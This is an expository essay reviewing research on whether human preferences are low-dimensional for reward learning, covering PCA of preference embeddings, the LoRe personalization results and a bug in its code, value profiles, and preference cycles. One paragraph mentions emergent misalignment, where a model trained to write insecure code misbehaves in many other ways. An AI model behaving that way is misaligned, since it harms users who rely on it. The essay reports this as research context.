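By a standard approximation, estimating $k$ weights from $N$ noisy choices worsens the average log score by about $k/2N$, on the scale where guessing scores 0.69. With ten weights, the score is worse by 0.033 after 150 choices and by 0.017 after 300. With 1,000 equally important weights, it would take 15,000 choices to reduce the difference to 0.033. The test could therefore distinguish ten dimensions from a thousand, although the curve has no sharp corner. It would be worse at distinguishing ten dimensions from ten large ones plus hundreds of small ones, and the small ones might matter a great deal in an unusual situation.

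### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx arrives at a similar hope through a different argument. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal. He has never met a cousin of Emmanuel Macron, yet he is confident that this person does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer it from other things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

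Many values are instrumental in this way, and de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for them. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other outcomes $x_i$:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i).$$

Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would lower her risk of flu from 20% to 8%, and avoiding flu is worth 50 to her. If she sees no other benefit in it, the vaccination is worth $50\times0.12=6$ to her. A learner given her beliefs and how much she minds flu could predict that she would want the vaccine without having seen her choose one.

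A learner who sees only that the vaccination is worth 6 to her cannot tell whether she values avoiding flu at 50 and expects the vaccine to cut her risk by 12 percentage points, or values it at 12 and expects a cut of 50 points. Alice's poker game had the same ambiguity between beliefs and wants.

De Font-Reaulx criticises inverse reinforcement learning for treating vaccination as rewarding in itself. The method can avoid this mistake if its model of the environment includes later infections, because it then separates immediate reward from long-run value. But the earlier theorems show that behaviour in one environment does not determine how to separate the two, so a learner could still assign the reward to the wrong outcome.

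His argument reduces the number of outcomes about which a learner needs direct evidence, but it does not show that people have few basic values. He cites neuroscience research in which the brain appears to compute expected values in a common currency. This supports the mechanism but does not establish how many basic values people have. A learner still has to get those values from behaviour or some other source, since by definition nobody holds them for the sake of anything else.

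### Components of half a million comparisons

A reward model for a chatbot usually turns each response into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a smaller set of directions in the space of embeddings. For each of 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by a GPT model, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. *Principal component analysis* then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, followed by the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

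For the smaller of their two reward models, this gave 2,048 directions. The researchers kept the first 100 and weighted them using five example comparisons for each quality they wanted to predict, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy on new comparisons was as follows:

| Method | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, no examples used | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| 100 random directions, weighted by examples | 84.8% | 87.5% |
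| First 100 components, weighted by examples | 90.0% | 93.1% |

(The middle row shows the better of two kinds of random direction.) Using more than 100 components brought little further gain. On another benchmark, accuracy stopped improving after about 15 examples, which resembles the levelling-off the post predicts. But each test measured one quality at a time, not everything one person wants.

Random directions produced most of the improvement for the smaller model, 13.4 of 18.6 points. The components added to this, and some matched recognisable qualities. One predicted 96% of the judgements about humour, compared with 69% for the single reward. The researchers picked it as the best of 100 on a test of about 80 comparisons, but chance could not explain its score, since the best of 100 random guessers would get only about 64%.

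However, the figure of 100 doesn't measure the number of dimensions in human preference, because the components describe how the responses vary. The analysis uses only the average of $zz^{\top}$, where $z$ is the difference between a pair's two embeddings. This average stays the same when $z$ becomes $-z$, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair would leave the components unchanged. People's preferences enter mainly through the five examples. Luo and colleagues give an approximate derivation that links preference learning to the components, but it requires a constant to be positive when its value is $-1/4$.

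### A few weights for each person

A more direct approach looks for dimensions in how people differ. Suppose $K$ shared reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_K$ cover everything that people disagree about. Person $u$ then has the reward

$$r_u=w_{u1}R_1+\dots+w_{uK}R_K,$$

and once the learner knows the shared functions, each new person adds only $K$ unknowns. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses this form, which is called *low-rank*. The aim, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) shares, is to keep apart opposite tastes that cancel out in a single reward.

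Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *LoRe*. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people from 75 countries, LoRe predicted 71.0% of new choices with fewer than four training examples per person on average, compared with 62.5% for one shared reward fitted to the same data. On summaries of Reddit posts rated by 40 annotators, it scored 66.5%, compared with 63.7%. It was most accurate with simulated users whose tastes were mixtures of ten existing reward models, scoring 93.8% to 96.0% depending on how much the users differed, compared with 86.4% to 93.2% for the shared reward. The experimenters had built a low-rank structure into those users, so that result is not evidence about whether real people have one.

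Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in LoRe's released code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list. This added stray brackets and quotation marks to the rejected responses only, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. They report that the LoRe team confirmed privately that the error had affected the published accuracies. The published PRISM accuracy was 71%, not 98%, so it is unclear how much of it the error explains.

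Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They fitted the model to 200 users of Community Alignment, another dataset of people comparing chatbot responses, in which a typical user made about 225 comparisons. The model correctly predicted 67% of new choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, whether the model had one shared reward function or twenty. For users the model had not seen before, fitting a personal part to five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1 point. The personal parts gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

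To test whether their method could detect real differences in taste, Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the same amount of data was enough to find a strong difference between people. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker tastes, or tastes that the embeddings represent in another way.

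In this study, one dimension predicted people's choices as well as twenty did, but it still got about a third of them wrong. Some of those errors may come from noise in people's answers. Others may come from tastes that a weighted sum of these embeddings cannot express, and adding dimensions of the same kind would not recover those tastes.

### Describing raters in words

Individual differences are easier to find in other kinds of judgement. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a rater's answers and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used this *value profile* to predict the rater's other answers. The researchers divided the improvement in prediction from using the profile by the improvement from using the original answers.

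In each of the four larger datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the usable information, meaning what the second model could learn from the answers, not all the variation between raters. The researchers then replaced the individual profiles with a few shared ones and assigned each rater to the best-fitting one.

Sorting people into two groups kept 60% of the information in DICES, in which 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic, and 51% in OpinionQA, a survey of American opinions. In both datasets, eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. Judgements of hate speech and of moral questions were harder to summarise, but grouping kept at least 20% of the information. The researchers treated each value, right or duty in the moral dataset as a separate rater, so its "raters" were not people.

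These groups also predicted answers better than the best single demographic question did. Two profile groups beat grouping by country for DICES, and four beat grouping by political ideology for OpinionQA. Individual profiles beat the full set of demographic facts in every dataset with demographic data except OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly informative.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested the profiles on PRISM, but its smaller sample made the results too noisy for a confident comparison. The two studies therefore need not conflict, since people may differ more consistently about politics and offensive language than about which chatbot answer is better.

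### The elephant objection

Some readers of the bottleneck post cited *emergent misalignment* as further evidence for its claim. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other ways. Often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control this behaviour. One reader took this to mean that a very small part of the model holds its understanding of morality.

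Another reader objected that such a direction only points to an understanding the model already has. A model probably has one direction, or very few, for "elephant" too, but sending a single number would not explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. The first reader largely agreed, and suggested that the concept of goodness lies in the weights the direction activates. A model with 8 billion one-byte weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, so a decent approximation of goodness fits in that space. The first reader also guessed that fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation in people's moral rankings, but had no measurements to support this.

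The objection also applies to value profiles. The three-word phrase "discomfort with stereotyping", from one of the profiles, helps to predict a rater's answers because the second model, which has 9 billion parameters, has already learned much about what people count as a stereotype. The number of dimensions measures how much a learner with that background knowledge must still find out about a person, not how much information the background knowledge contains.

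This distinction weakens the post's conclusion, but the low dimension can still be useful. A few comparisons might show which of a pretrained model's concepts a person cares about, provided the model has the right ones. But if its concept of harm differs from the person's, the same comparisons may only select the wrong concept.

Another reply was an objection to the evolutionary argument. Machines trained with a simple objective can learn complicated things from complicated data, so a brain with simple built-in rewards could acquire complicated values from experience. Any effective learner also needs a bias towards simple solutions, so to the extent that values are simple, a genetic bottleneck may not be the reason.

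### Narrow questions and similar raters

A small number of components may reflect the questions more than the people who answer them. In the commuter's own town, for example, one component, "flat and by the river", explains all the variation between her options, although she has separate tastes for flatness and for being by the river.

Raters in DICES judged only toxicity, so it is not surprising that a general sensitivity to offence explains much of their disagreement. The OpinionQA study used 77 questions from one round of an American survey, and two of the groups it found were largely liberals and conservatives. Neither dataset would show a difference over privacy or animal welfare, for example, without questions on that topic. The choice of raters matters too, because if everyone in a sample likes clear answers equally, clarity will not appear as a dimension of disagreement, however much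 they all care about it.

The share of variance that a component explains is also a poor guide to its importance. In *Alignment is Localized*, which the post quotes, four components that explained about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly the whole effect of training a model on preferences. The components that explained the rest had little to do with that effect. Even a component that predicts judgements well does not show what caused them. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different sets of values could produce the same ratings, and that their method may pick one arbitrarily.

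### Reward models that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

The same ambiguity affects trained reward models. In the studies by Bose and Eldagla, each embedding contains 4,096 numbers. A typical Community Alignment user supplies about 225 comparisons, so even knowing the exact odds for each one would leave at least 3,871 dimensions of that user's weights undetermined. Even after Eldagla and colleagues corrected LoRe's code, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones. Their own model predicted only 72.5% of the training comparisons but 67% of new ones.

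They also compared the shared direction they learned with that of the pretrained reward model. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, but their scores correlated at 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment.

For example, suppose one model gives three features the weights (0.1, 1, 0) and another gives them (0.1, 0, 1). The cosine between these weights is about 0.01. If the features vary independently in one dataset, and the first has a standard deviation 15 times that of the others, the correlation between the two models' scores will be about 0.7, because that feature contributes to both scores. On new data where all three features vary equally, the correlation drops to 0.01. An engineer who saw only the first dataset might think the models had learned much the same preference.

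Eldagla and colleagues found a sign of this problem in practice. The direction they learned from PRISM predicted choices better than the pretrained model on PRISM (63% against 59%) but worse on Community Alignment. The two datasets come from different people, though, so differences in taste may explain part of the failure.

The names for the learned directions are also uncertain. The shared reward functions $R_k$ are not identifiable, because mixing them and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves all the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore compared only the combined directions with concepts such as confidence and repetition, which they defined using example texts. When a second language model wrote the examples from the same instructions, the new direction for repetition pointed partly the opposite way from the original one, with a cosine of −0.25.

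The pretrained model may determine what the comparisons leave open. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), researchers had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to a prompt, then compared the kinds of words that scored highest and lowest. Publicly available reward models built on Llama differed systematically in their values from those built on Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of the preference data. The preferences they recovered in that experiment therefore depended partly on the base model.

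### When no single reward fits

More data and better embeddings would narrow these gaps, but they cannot help when the pooled preferences contradict each other. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example with three responses, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. Three annotators who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB would produce this pattern if they always followed their rankings.

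Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds of two to one require a reward difference of 0.69, so the three differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08. But the differences between any three numbers must add up to zero around a cycle, because it ends where it began. A single reward therefore fits best when it scores all three responses equally, which predicts an even split for every pair.

Dong and colleagues prove that the avoidable error of any reward model divides into two parts. One comes from responses that have the same embedding although people distinguish them. The other comes from contradictory cycles of preference that remain among responses with different embeddings. A more detailed embedding reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more cycles.

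In the example, an embedding that represents A and C identically hides the cycle. A beats B two thirds of the time and C beats B one third of the time, so the merged response and B appear evenly matched. The reward model again predicts an even split for every pair, and its total error is the same as with a perfect embedding, although the source of the error is different.

Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot answers. As the embeddings became more detailed, the first kind of error fell and the second rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, extra detail cannot worsen the best possible fit, because a reward model can ignore it. The intermediate minimum must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards.

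Each of the three annotators is consistent and has a reward function. If we score each annotator's first choice 1, second choice 0 and third choice −1, the three sets of scores for A, B and C are (1, 0, −1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). These add up to zero, so two shared reward functions can describe all three people exactly, provided that weights can be negative. Their preferences are low-dimensional and can be recovered if each person has their own weights. But a company that has to give all three the same response still needs a rule for choosing that response, and their comparisons do not provide one.
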